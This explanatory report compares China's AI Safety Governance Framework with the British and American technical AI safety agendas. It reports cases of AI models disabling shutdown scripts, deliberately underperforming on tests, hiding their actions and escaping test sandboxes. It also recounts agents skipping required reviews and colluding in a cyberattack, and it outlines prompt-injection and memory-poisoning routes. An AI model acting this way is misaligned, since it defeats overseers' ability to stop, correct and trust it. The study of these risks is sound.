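# Chinese and Western National Agendas for Technical AI Safety Research

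## Who sets the agendas, and what their terms mean

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work on measuring, preventing or limiting harm from AI systems. Companies and universities do much of it, but governments and state-backed institutes in China, the United Kingdom and the United States now publish priorities for which risks to measure, which protections to build and which failures to study first. Observers usually say that the Chinese priorities focus on controlling AI systems and policing what they write, while the British and American priorities focus on models that pursue goals nobody gave them or that could help someone build a weapon. If this contrast is wrong, the two sides may be duplicating work they could share.

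Some official wording does not fit the contrast between Chinese and Western agendas well. In 2021 China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) treats this as an early sign of official concern about powerful systems. Late in 2026 the British prime minister told a committee of MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. Similar sentences can still stand for quite different programmes of work, depending on who wrote them and what the writer has the power to make others do.

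A national research agenda is a public statement, by a government or a body it backs, of the problems it wants researchers to solve. China, Britain and the United States each lack a single agenda that binds everyone, because different bodies hold the power to give orders, the money and the technical knowledge. China's nearest equivalent is the AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by a standards committee. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes a research agenda. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* shows that CAISI, the American testing centre, takes its work from a White House policy document, America's AI Action Plan.

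### The Chinese bodies

China's binding rules on AI come from several ministries and agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A 2023 regulation on generative AI, for instance, requires providers to evaluate their services, which Singer and colleagues interpret as aimed mainly at politically sensitive output. Such rules determine what companies must test, but they don't set research topics for university laboratories.

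TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, drafts technical standards and issues the Framework. The Framework's recommendations don't bind developers unless a regulator turns them into rules. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that builds and tests models and has no authority over companies.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the body that foreigners most often take to be China's counterpart to UK AISI. In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit on advanced AI at Bletchley Park and invited China, despite some controversy. Britain and the United States announced state AI safety institutes at the same time. According to Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, these institutes gave a small group of well-connected Chinese experts a model to copy. The group included the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the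 policy scholar Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Enthusiasm for a Chinese institute surfaced at a Beijing conference in June 2024. A month later the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks it meant. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete to become China's institute, and some put up websites on which they claimed to be it already.

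A network of these existing institutions emerged in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. It joins universities (above all Tsinghua), government-backed research centres such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and research groups under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues found no staff, research team or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. In mid-2025 its main function was to represent China in talks with foreign institutes and to advise the government at home. Fu wrote that it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry had given it.

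An institute with its own testing staff can negotiate access to models, run the same tests on several companies' products and take responsibility for the results. A network such as CnAISDA leaves those jobs to its members. Several of them, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models, for risks ranging from output that the state considers harmful to its image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues add that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. The arrangement spares the government from choosing among rival institutions and keeps its regulatory options open. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations. UK AISI's output is better compared with the work of CnAISDA's members, because a comparison with CnAISDA's own output would underestimate how much testing goes on in China.

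### The British and American institutes

UK AISI is the best equipped of the state testing bodies described here. According to its website, the AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, over £15 million in grants for outside researchers and access to leading models before their release. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Because the institute can fund research as well as do it, its agenda has some influence over academics who want the money.

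The British institute cannot give orders to developers. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated that it "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers of access to models among the gaps in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs want a separate regulator with power to halt dangerous training or deployment, while the institute supplies the technical evidence. Without statutory powers, the institute relies on developers' goodwill for access. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* reported in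 October 2026 that the institute had "once again" received early access to major American models, which implies that it had lost that access for a time.

Some of this may change. In October 2026 the government added a clause on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which MPs were still debating in late November. How much power the clause would give the government is hard to judge from the commentary. Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, reads it in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, with sanctions for those that refuse. Miller, a vendor who wants stricter rules, describes in *Cyber security* a narrower government power to gather information after an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps with tools) has escaped oversight and caused an incident.

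The American counterpart sits inside NIST, the standards agency of the Department of Commerce. Most documents call it CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although its name has since changed again. It evaluates models for risks to national security, develops guidelines and helps industry write voluntary standards. Its access to American models also rests on voluntary agreements, and Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* describes three of them. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*, put the budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and found that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. However, CAISI did help to issue guidance on AI incidents in October 2026. It seems to have stopped publishing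 its reports on how particular models perform, which are the documents that would show what it works on.

Stronger agencies also work in CAISI's field. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models. Heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* explains that the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as advanced. In October the White House planned to bring in three of CAISI's senior officials, according to a report relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Offices that publish little may therefore increasingly set American priorities.

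### New names in London and Washington

The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It dropped some social harms from its work but kept the problem of systems that do not behave as intended, although the new name suggests a shift from accidents and misbehaving models towards criminals and hostile states. The founding paper covered both safety and security, and set out four kinds of evaluation: abilities useful to attackers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. By 2026 the institute's examples of its research no longer included bias, discrimination and privacy, but did include alignment, control and the ability of models to evade control, alongside cyberattack.

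American officials were more outspoken about the break. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The US Department of Commerce quoted him as saying that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The rename signalled hostility to regulation more than an end to testing, since the new centre kept the task of evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also gained an openly national role, which includes assessing rivals' systems and resisting foreign regulation of American technology.

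A second American change came in September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now. The tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely match those of 2025, with the new term replacing the old, so "SI" in an American document from late 2026 does not by itself indicate a new research programme.

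### The basic terms

Translation adds a difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, in the sense of freedom from accidents, and security, in the sense of protection from attacks or threats to the state. One sentence in the document that CnAISDA presented at its launch uses the word for both ideas. In the English version, which Singer and colleagues reprint, that sentence calls for better "AI safety" and then for "AI security research networks". A Chinese programme for AI *anquan* may therefore concern a faulty model, a hacked one or one that prints forbidden opinions, and readers need its details to know which. For the same reason, the British institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" can disappear in Chinese.

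Content security, the narrowest of the Chinese aims, means keeping a model from producing unlawful or politically forbidden text or images. A chatbot that accurately answers a question about a banned political subject fails a content security test, even if the answer harms no one.

Controllability is the aim that people can direct, interrupt and correct an AI system at all times. For example, an agent is controllable in one respect if it stops halfway through a task when its operator tells it to. Loss of control is the failure in which a system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. British officials already had a list of warning signs in 2023: the ability to deceive operators, to copy itself without help, and to adapt when people try to intervene. An incident in July 2026 partly resembled a loss of control. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* recounts how about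 1,200 AI agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged some 70,000 messages over several days without anyone noticing, and how 700 of them carried out a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. American guidance now also addresses such cases, in different terms. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes its subject as agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' rules.

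A model is misaligned when it follows goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend, whether or not anyone can stop it. Miller reports that his company's own agents changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews although nobody had asked them to. His firm has an interest in such stories, but the example is clear. It also shows that misalignment can occur without loss of control, because the company's defences stopped an agent that tried to fetch secrets from its live systems. UK AISI makes the same distinction when it asks how people can oversee systems that are "even somewhat misaligned".

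A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack autonomously. A model can cause such harm without disobeying anyone. Suppose someone who wants to make a chemical weapon asks a model how to do it. The model answers fully, corrects a step on request and stops when told to. Its developer could switch it off at any moment, but this prevents harm only if someone knows there is a reason to do so. The model is fully controllable by the definition above, yet it has helped to build a weapon.

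Test results suggest that the case is plausible. The company Scale AI, working with the American centre, wrote 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm and tested roughly 30 advanced models on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models answered in most cases even where they had recognised the dual use. Answering such a question is often right, since most chemists mean no harm. But the models did not become more reluctant as the risk rose and the benefit fell, which is more troubling. Fixing this requires tests of what a model knows and safeguards that withhold the harmful part. Better ways to interrupt a model would not help, so a country that worked on controllability alone would leave the problem unsolved.

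Several kinds of evidence bear on whether any country does so, and they differ in what they can prove. Official texts show what a body says it wants, though the wording is sometimes tailored to the audience. CnAISDA's English name, for example, puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. Comparative readings by outside scholars can correct for a single reader's choice of quotations, but they also miss whatever the texts leave out. Published tests are closer to evidence of what an institute does, because they take staff time, but an institute can also withhold its results. Release rules show which risks a state considers serious enough to impose work on companies. Counts of grants and papers indicate the scale of the effort but reveal little about its quality. Documents that both sides have signed, or agreed to discuss, show the topics on which they accept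 the same words, but signing a document takes far fewer resources than running a laboratory.

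## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

The standards committee TC260 has published a version of the AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes the second version as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. If the usual description of the Chinese agenda is right, most of the Framework should concern people's control over AI systems or the content those systems produce.

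The Framework is not binding. However, Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they oversee AI products. A company that ignores the Framework may therefore have a harder time with its regulator later.

According to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the release notice on the site of the state news agency Xinhua, TC260 wrote version 3.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The administration's data and technology support centre, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, other research institutes and companies also took part. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on a South Korean news site, counts 26 organisations and describes how the advice can gain force by passing into national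 standards, then into rules for particular industries, and finally into the way companies grade their own systems. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the yearly updates as the administration's way of keeping its influence over AI policy. The Framework may therefore give early notice of future rules, although any particular recommendation may not become one.

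TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three classes by their source and matches each class with technical measures and with governance measures, such as rules, standards and duties for companies. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment, as when a chatbot invents a legal precedent. Application risks arise when people misuse AI or when it goes wrong in use, as when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write letters to pensioners. Derivative risks are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, as when law firms stop hiring juniors because of chatbots, and they include the possibility that AI escapes human control. The English headings use both "secondary" and "derivative" for this last class, but the Chinese term is the same.

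### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, during China's annual cybersecurity week. It also supplied an English text, and the introduction to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists promoting consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and research institutes as one purpose. Foreign readers were therefore part of the audience, and some of the wording probably serves diplomacy as much as engineering. The principles were broad, and DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) highlights a "people-centered approach" and the development of "AI for good". According to Wen, the first version concentrated on inherent and application risks.

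Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. People's Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* reports that the preface attributed the quick revision to technical progress "beyond expectation". Models had become much better at reasoning, and developers had released small but capable models that anyone could download and run. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, notes that the overall structure stayed the same while the risk classes became finer. TC260 also introduced principles for grading risks by severity and added a class of derivative risks. One of these was a marked fall in demand for labour as capital, technology and data become more important in the economy.

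The second version also gained a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called this a "major leap" and wrote that the aim had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. A new appendix on trustworthy AI required ultimate human control and value alignment, meaning that a model's behaviour should fit human values. Wang's commentary appeared on the Cyberspace Administration's website, so it is closer to an official explanation than an independent assessment, but it shows that the authorities wanted readers to notice the change.

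Another entry in version 2.0 used "loss of control" in a different sense, to mean losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Training data may include basic knowledge of such weapons, and some systems can look up more with a search tool, so extremists could use a model to design and make them. The knowledge then spreads beyond the existing control regimes for weapons. The entry therefore describes a dangerous capability of the kind that British and American institutes test for, and someone who judged the Chinese agenda by how often the word "control" appears would wrongly count it as evidence of a different priority.

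### Self-improvement and deception in version 3.0

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of cybersecurity week in Jinan. TC260 explains in the preface that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks: models can plan over longer periods and remember more, and agents can use tools and work across several applications. Cyberattacks have become more automated as a result, and dangers that used to stay online can now reach the physical world.

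The preface then describes a self-accelerating trend in which models and algorithms learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively, so that each improvement helps to produce the next. The committee calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this development will go beyond what people can foresee and control. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) summarises the passage as a warning that the trend could exceed human control. The Chinese wording is a little more cautious, since it leaves that question open, but it presents the acceleration as already visible, which is a strong statement for an official committee.

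Chinese officials and media took a very different tone towards American warnings. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, on the day of the release a China Daily editorial called American AI executives' proposals to moderate development a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and a foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering". A country can take a risk seriously and still distrust the rival who warns about it. Some Chinese executives seem to feel less urgency than the preface expresses. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worry American companies, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to experience them, according to The Korea Times.

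In its principles, TC260 makes innovation and development the first priority, while calling for timely measures against risks to the public, national security and human survival. It also calls for active study of common guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, a research task for policy scholars as much as for engineers.

Principle 1.5, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, keeps the theme introduced a year earlier and singles out agents whose behaviour gets out of control. The committee wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. Most of these measures are work for legislators and regulators, but technical monitoring first requires research into which signs in an agent's behaviour reliably precede a failure.

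The clearest statement of the problem is item 2.1.1(d), under the heading of behaviour that departs from expectations. To complete a task or reach a goal, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safety protections. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. This closely matches what British and American researchers call misalignment. TC260 classes this behaviour as an inherent risk, and so treats it as a flaw in the model that can appear without an attacker.

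A box beside the item describes three kinds of reported cases. Some models, after a user told them to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Still others exploited weaknesses in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real systems. The committee concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI and the validity of safety tests.

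The box attributes these cases to industry reports and names no model, so it shows that officials accept the problem but adds no new evidence. The last kind of case closely resembles the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Chinese models may have similar faults. The Korea Times reports a finding by the American company Frontier Security that Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in a sandbox (an isolated testing environment) during a cybersecurity test. The newspaper also cites a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, co-written by the company's founder, that describes agents' behaviour as potentially untrustworthy.

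Hidden abilities are a problem for a scheme that matches safeguards to risk. If a model deliberately performs badly on a test of its hacking skills, the tester will assign it too low a risk category and recommend safeguards that are too weak. Repeating the test wouldn't help, since the model could recognise it again. Researchers would need either tests that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use or ways to detect deliberate underperformance from its internal workings.

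### Agents, robots and cyberattacks

According to OhmyNews, the largest structural change in version 3.0 is its separate entries for agents and for embodied AI, which acts through a physical body such as a robot or a vehicle. TC260 divides the dangers of agents into four areas: identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory.

If a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, a thief could steal the agent's login details and order payments in its name, or hide an instruction in a web page that gives the agent a new goal. A compromised tool could return the wrong account number. An attacker could also plant that number in the agent's long-term memory, and the agent might pay the wrong account months later, when no one is still looking for an attack. Companies already know how to protect logins and limit permissions. It is harder to make an agent reliably distinguish its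 owner's instructions from other text it reads, because both reach the model as language.

Embodied AI can also injure people directly. Poor light, blocked views or deliberate sensor interference can give a robot a false picture of its surroundings, and model hallucinations or faulty control software can then lead it to damage equipment or hurt someone. TC260 also lists emotional dependence on machines that look or behave like people, and unclear responsibility after an accident. Another entry covers groups of machines, such as warehouse robots or connected vehicles, in which one faulty unit can cause others to fail. Tests of a single robot might miss this because the failure can come from how the machines coordinate.

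The section on cyberattacks describes three dangers. First, AI lets people with little skill carry out complicated attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. Second, it weakens defences that rely on fixed rules or samples of known attacks, because automated attackers can change their methods. Third, an agent with a legitimate task can overstep its rules, form an intention to attack and carry out the attack itself, even without a malicious user.

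A second box explains how this could happen. Developers give agents access to networks and files and the ability to run programs. If the limits on the model's behaviour, the isolation of its environment and the live monitoring are all inadequate, faulty reasoning leads directly to real actions. The committee notes that advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks in research and testing, and have broken through the limits of their test environments. The distinction between misuse and autonomous attack matters for research because a filter that refuses requests to hack a hospital won't stop an agent that chooses hacking as a way to fulfil a harmless request.

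### Export controls and forbidden content

Item 2.1.4(c) lists foreign export controls as a safety risk. TC260 writes that individual countries use technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to block the global AI supply chain, which could cut off chips, software, tools and services. TC260 classifies this as an inherent risk, alongside flaws in chips and software components.

However, the entry on chip shortages fits the "security" meaning of *anquan* better than the "safety" meaning, because a shortage is not a flaw in a model. Export controls might reduce safety indirectly, for instance if a developer lost access to security updates, but the harm named in the entry is the loss of supply. Research on Chinese-made chips would address that loss without making any AI system less dangerous. The appendix on trustworthy AI also contains political entries, which according to OhmyNews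 include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

Content security appears in several places in the framework and often overlaps with other problems. Item 2.1.1(c) covers attackers who insert malicious instructions into a model's input to bypass its guardrails and make it produce unlawful information. Item 2.1.3(a) covers false or biased training data, which disturbs the alignment of the model's values and may also lead to unlawful output. "Alignment" therefore has a broader meaning in the framework than it usually does in English. Chinese research on alignment may aim to stop a model from deceiving its operators, to stop it from expressing banned political views, or both.

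The OhmyNews commentary lists other entries that are more political and cultural, including unlawful information that threatens the state's ideological security, cognitive warfare (attempts to manipulate what a population believes), the loss of cultural diversity, and "information cocoons", in which people see only what matches their existing tastes. It also mentions a case study on poisoning through generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing web pages so that chatbots will repeat their claims.

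Some of the technical work on content would be useful beyond censorship. A guardrail that resists malicious instructions can help enforce a ban on nerve agent recipes as well as one on political criticism, and a method that finds claims planted in a chatbot's sources can catch false medical advice. The test questions are much less useful abroad because they are based on what Chinese law forbids, so a foreign laboratory would have to write its own.

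### Grading and the rules for agents

TC260 grades AI systems on three dimensions to determine how much protection they need: the setting in which people use the system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. A model that summarises minutes for one office would presumably rank low on setting and scale. The same model would rank higher if thousands of clinics used it to suggest drug doses. Unlike grading by capability alone, this approach can justify strict measures for a fairly weak model in a sensitive job.

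OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 adds a five-level scale with detailed rules for particular industries. SESEC dates the principle of grading to version 2.0, so probably only the detail is new. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published on China National Radio's website 央广网, also reports a stronger emphasis on matching measures to the level of risk and making them practical.

The grading scheme's setting and scale criteria are relatively easy to observe, because a company knows who uses its product and for what. A model's level of intelligence is still difficult to measure, since it has to come from tests and item 2.1.1(d) gives reasons to doubt their results. An evaluator who took both the grading scheme and that item seriously might place a model one level higher than its test score suggested, at least until better tests exist.

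The longest of the three appendices is on agents and fills about nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with about three for the whole catalogue of inherent risks. According to OhmyNews, the appendix asks organisations to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and to have a person approve high-risk operations. When an organisation retires an agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running. China has already issued a separate standard on agent identity.

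The commentary compares these steps to hiring, supervising and dismissing an employee, and concludes that China now treats agents as actors within an organisation. That may read too much into the steps, since companies already manage ordinary software accounts in much the same way without regarding the software as staff. The measures are useful because they limit the damage even when nobody understands why an agent misbehaved. For example, an agent without permission to make payments cannot empty an account, whatever its goals are.

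Human approval offers less protection if an AI agent requests it hundreds of times a day, because people soon start approving requests without reading them. Experiments with real users are needed to determine which operations a person should review and how much information that person needs to judge them.

### Research problems and routine duties

The third part of version 3.0 lists technical countermeasures for each class of risk. 央广网 describes the approach as "walking on two legs", meaning technology and management. The technical measures it names are safety testing, content recognition, and traceability, the ability to trace where an output or action came from. The management measures are clear responsibilities for companies, internal rules, and emergency procedures.

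The management measures are duties that a company can fulfil with existing knowledge, such as appointing someone to be responsible for a model, or writing and rehearsing an emergency plan. Much of the data section also calls for diligence more than new research. TC260 names missing records of where training data came from, incomplete labelling rules and poorly trained labellers as sources of risk, and these problems can do real harm.

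Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology support centre, told state media that China lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. Some of this testing is routine, and some requires research. An engineer can easily check for a known backdoor, which is a hidden weakness that an attacker can trigger. Searching a large model for an unknown one is much harder, because the model may behave normally until it receives a trigger that only the attacker knows.

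According to Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, officials want companies to assess themselves, outside bodies to verify the results and regulators to check again. The content of the tests would change with the technology. These layers of checking can catch a careless or dishonest company, but they offer less protection against a model that recognises when it is being tested, because it could mislead all three testers in the same way. The scheme therefore depends on the unsolved research problem of how to test such a model reliably.

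Similarly, engineers can make part of an agent's behaviour traceable by logging every tool it used and every file it opened, but the log does not show why the agent chose those steps. TC260 acknowledges this gap in item 2.1.2(a), where it writes that the opaque reasoning of deep learning systems makes errors hard to predict, correct and attribute. Recognising forbidden content is mostly an engineering problem once officials have decided what to forbid, although people keep finding new wording to evade filters.

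The catalogue of risks contains several other open research problems. The committee states that solving the problem of invented answers still requires breakthroughs in both theory and technology, and that decisions based on statistics cannot be completely reliable. It attributes unreliable safety mechanisms to insufficient alignment during training, which means that a model has not learned its safety rules well. Neural networks may also fail when conditions change or when someone deliberately feeds them misleading inputs. Synthetic data, which models generate for training other models, can accumulate errors and make later models worse.

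TC260 points out that users can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open-weight models, and that developers cannot repair every copy once people have downloaded it. It also criticises closed models, because a single company sets their rules and outsiders struggle to audit them. Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models heavily, as CNA notes, so China has a practical interest in safeguards that still work after someone modifies a model. Researchers elsewhere could use such safeguards too.

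The Chinese text of version 3.0 devotes about six pages to technical countermeasures and about fourteen to governance measures and guidelines for developers, operators and users. Page counts are a crude measure, but these fit OhmyNews's description of the Framework as a practical manual. The Framework gives companies plenty of guidance on how to behave, but a scientist looking for a research topic will find the list of risks more useful than most of the advice.

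### How well the usual label fits

Only a minority of the risks in the catalogue's first 28 entries fit the label "controllability and content security". The 28 entries run from the inherent risks to the entries on agents, embodied AI and cyberattacks, and the table sorts them by main concern.

| Main concern | Number of entries | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | 5 | Unexpected model behaviour; agents' permissions; agents' planning; failures in groups of robots; autonomous cyberattack |
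| Content security | 2 | Malicious instructions that lead to unlawful output; unsuitable training data |
| Neither | 21 | Invented answers, weak safety mechanisms, opaque reasoning, bias, poor robustness, six data problems, three risks in computing and supply, agents' tools and memory, three risks of single robots, and the effects of AI on cyber offence and defence |

Some entries could be classified differently. Weak safety mechanisms, for instance, might count towards controllability, since a model that has not learned its safety rules is harder to direct. Moving a few entries would not change the overall pattern. However, the count understates content security, because the political and cultural entries that OhmyNews lists come later in the catalogue. According to the same commentary, version 3.0 also includes all the catastrophic risks in the American debate, so the later entries are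 not all about content.

The "neither" group is large because TC260 is a cybersecurity standards committee, and many of its entries are problems that such a committee would look for in any software, such as stolen credentials, faulty components, and leaked data. Others are long-standing machine learning questions, including bias and robustness, that British and American researchers also work on.

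Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told reporters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them, according to CNA. The Framework supports his point about agreement better than his point about priorities, because it lists risks with little indication of which come first. The usual label may describe Chinese enforcement more accurately than it describes the Framework. The 2023 regulation on generative AI requires evaluations that seem to be aimed mainly at political content, whereas the Framework's entry on models that deceive their evaluators is only advice.

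## The British and American research agendas

UK AISI published a research agenda in May 2025 that assigns each team a problem to solve, so it shows priorities more clearly than TC260's catalogue of risks does. The United States has no equivalent document. Readers have to infer American priorities from CAISI's mandate, a White House plan and a series of NIST papers, which cover misalignment much less than the British agenda does.

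UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes the institute's work at one point in time and omits some methods and aims because they are too sensitive to publish. The institute prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially those that the most advanced models make worse. A chatbot helping with a cyberattack therefore matters much more than one inventing a legal precedent. The institute also looks for solutions that a government body is well placed to deliver.

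### Cyberattack, weapons and crime

The cyber misuse team studies which attacks AI could make possible or more frequent, and which missing ability currently holds attackers back. With the National Cyber Security Centre and other partners, it describes attacks that would do serious harm, lists the abilities a model would need to support them, and builds tests for those abilities. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated tests. These are quick but often underestimate what a skilled attacker could get out of a model, so cyber specialists also work with the model directly to find out how little human help it needs to finish a task.

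The team also planned to compare unskilled people who have an AI model with unskilled people who have only the internet. Researchers call the difference between the two groups' results uplift. Suppose 10% of novices can break into a practice network with only a search engine, and 30% can do it with a model. The uplift is then 20 percentage points, which testing the model by itself could not show. Other cyber research concerns defence, including ways to give defenders better access to AI than attackers have.

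UK AISI calls its work on chemical and biological misuse "dual-use science", because a model that is good at laboratory science can help both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner. The agenda defines the domain without giving details, but two studies that AISI published in October 2026 give a better idea of the research questions. One is about whether developers can make an open-weight protein model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data. The other is about whether AI coding agents can rebuild a published biological tool from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool becomes less useful.

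AISI's criminal misuse team wants to know which crimes AI is most likely to increase and how readily models help with them. In one exercise, AISI and its government partners wrote requests for help with crime, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its internal controls. Some requests were openly harmful, while others had possible innocent uses. The team reworded them to make a large set, ran them on several models, and had another language model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. AISI acknowledges that the exercise covered only text and single exchanges, and that it measured whether models complied, which doesn't establish whether a reply would tell a criminal anything new.

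### Autonomous systems, influence and society

The autonomous systems team studies models that might cause catastrophic harm without meaningful human oversight. It asks whether a model could defeat the restrictions developers place on it, and whether it would try.

The team borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to answer the first of these questions. One is fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. One such accident would be a model copying itself across the internet. The model might have to obtain its own parameters, rent a computer, pay for it and start the copy running. The team wrote 50 test tasks for abilities of this kind. A single pass-or-fail test would not distinguish a model that can do everything except pay from one that can do none of these steps, even though the first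 is closer to copying itself.

To learn whether a model would try, the team plans to measure its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has the choice. These include self-preservation and undermining human control. Rare misbehaviour is difficult to detect. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, a tester who observes 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, although a popular product might perform that many runs in a minute. The team is also particularly concerned about sandbagging, the deliberate underperformance that TC260 describes in item 2.1.1(d). Unlike TC260, the British institute names methods that might detect it, such as looking for signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

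The human influence team studies how far AI systems can persuade, deceive or subtly steer people. It runs laboratory studies with human participants on open persuasion, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence that people do not notice. One study is a game in which a detective chats with another player and tries to work out that player's gender, while the other player is told either to be honest or to deceive. An AI system can take either role, so researchers can compare its skill at lying and at spotting lies with a person's. The institute believes such skills could contribute to loss of control, since a model that can manipulate its operators may not need to get past any technical barrier.

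Societal resilience, a new activity in 2025, covers risks that come from the widespread use of AI even when no single system fails badly. UK AISI studies how businesses and individuals are adopting AI and what large-scale dangers result. Its examples include overreliance on AI, unstable markets in which many agents interact, job losses, and the use of AI in critical infrastructure. The researchers combine adoption figures with interviews and field observation. Many of these risks would fall under derivative risks in TC260's Framework.

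### Tests and safeguards

All these domains depend on tests, and UK AISI has two teams that study the tests themselves. The science of evaluation team studies how far the results can be trusted. Long tasks are expensive to run, so a tester may have only a few results for each model, and two successes in five attempts give only a rough idea of a model's true success rate. As one remedy, the team is exploring a hierarchical Bayesian model, a statistical method that combines those five attempts with the same model's results on related tasks and other models' results on the same task. This makes the estimate more precise, provided the tasks are related in the way the statistician assumes.

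The other team, which works on capabilities post-training, studies what a model can do at its best. A model that fails a task may succeed once someone gives it the right tools or instructions. The team therefore writes better prompts, builds software tools and sometimes trains the model further before the institute draws conclusions. Otherwise a government might judge a model safe and find a few months later that hobbyists had made it dangerous.

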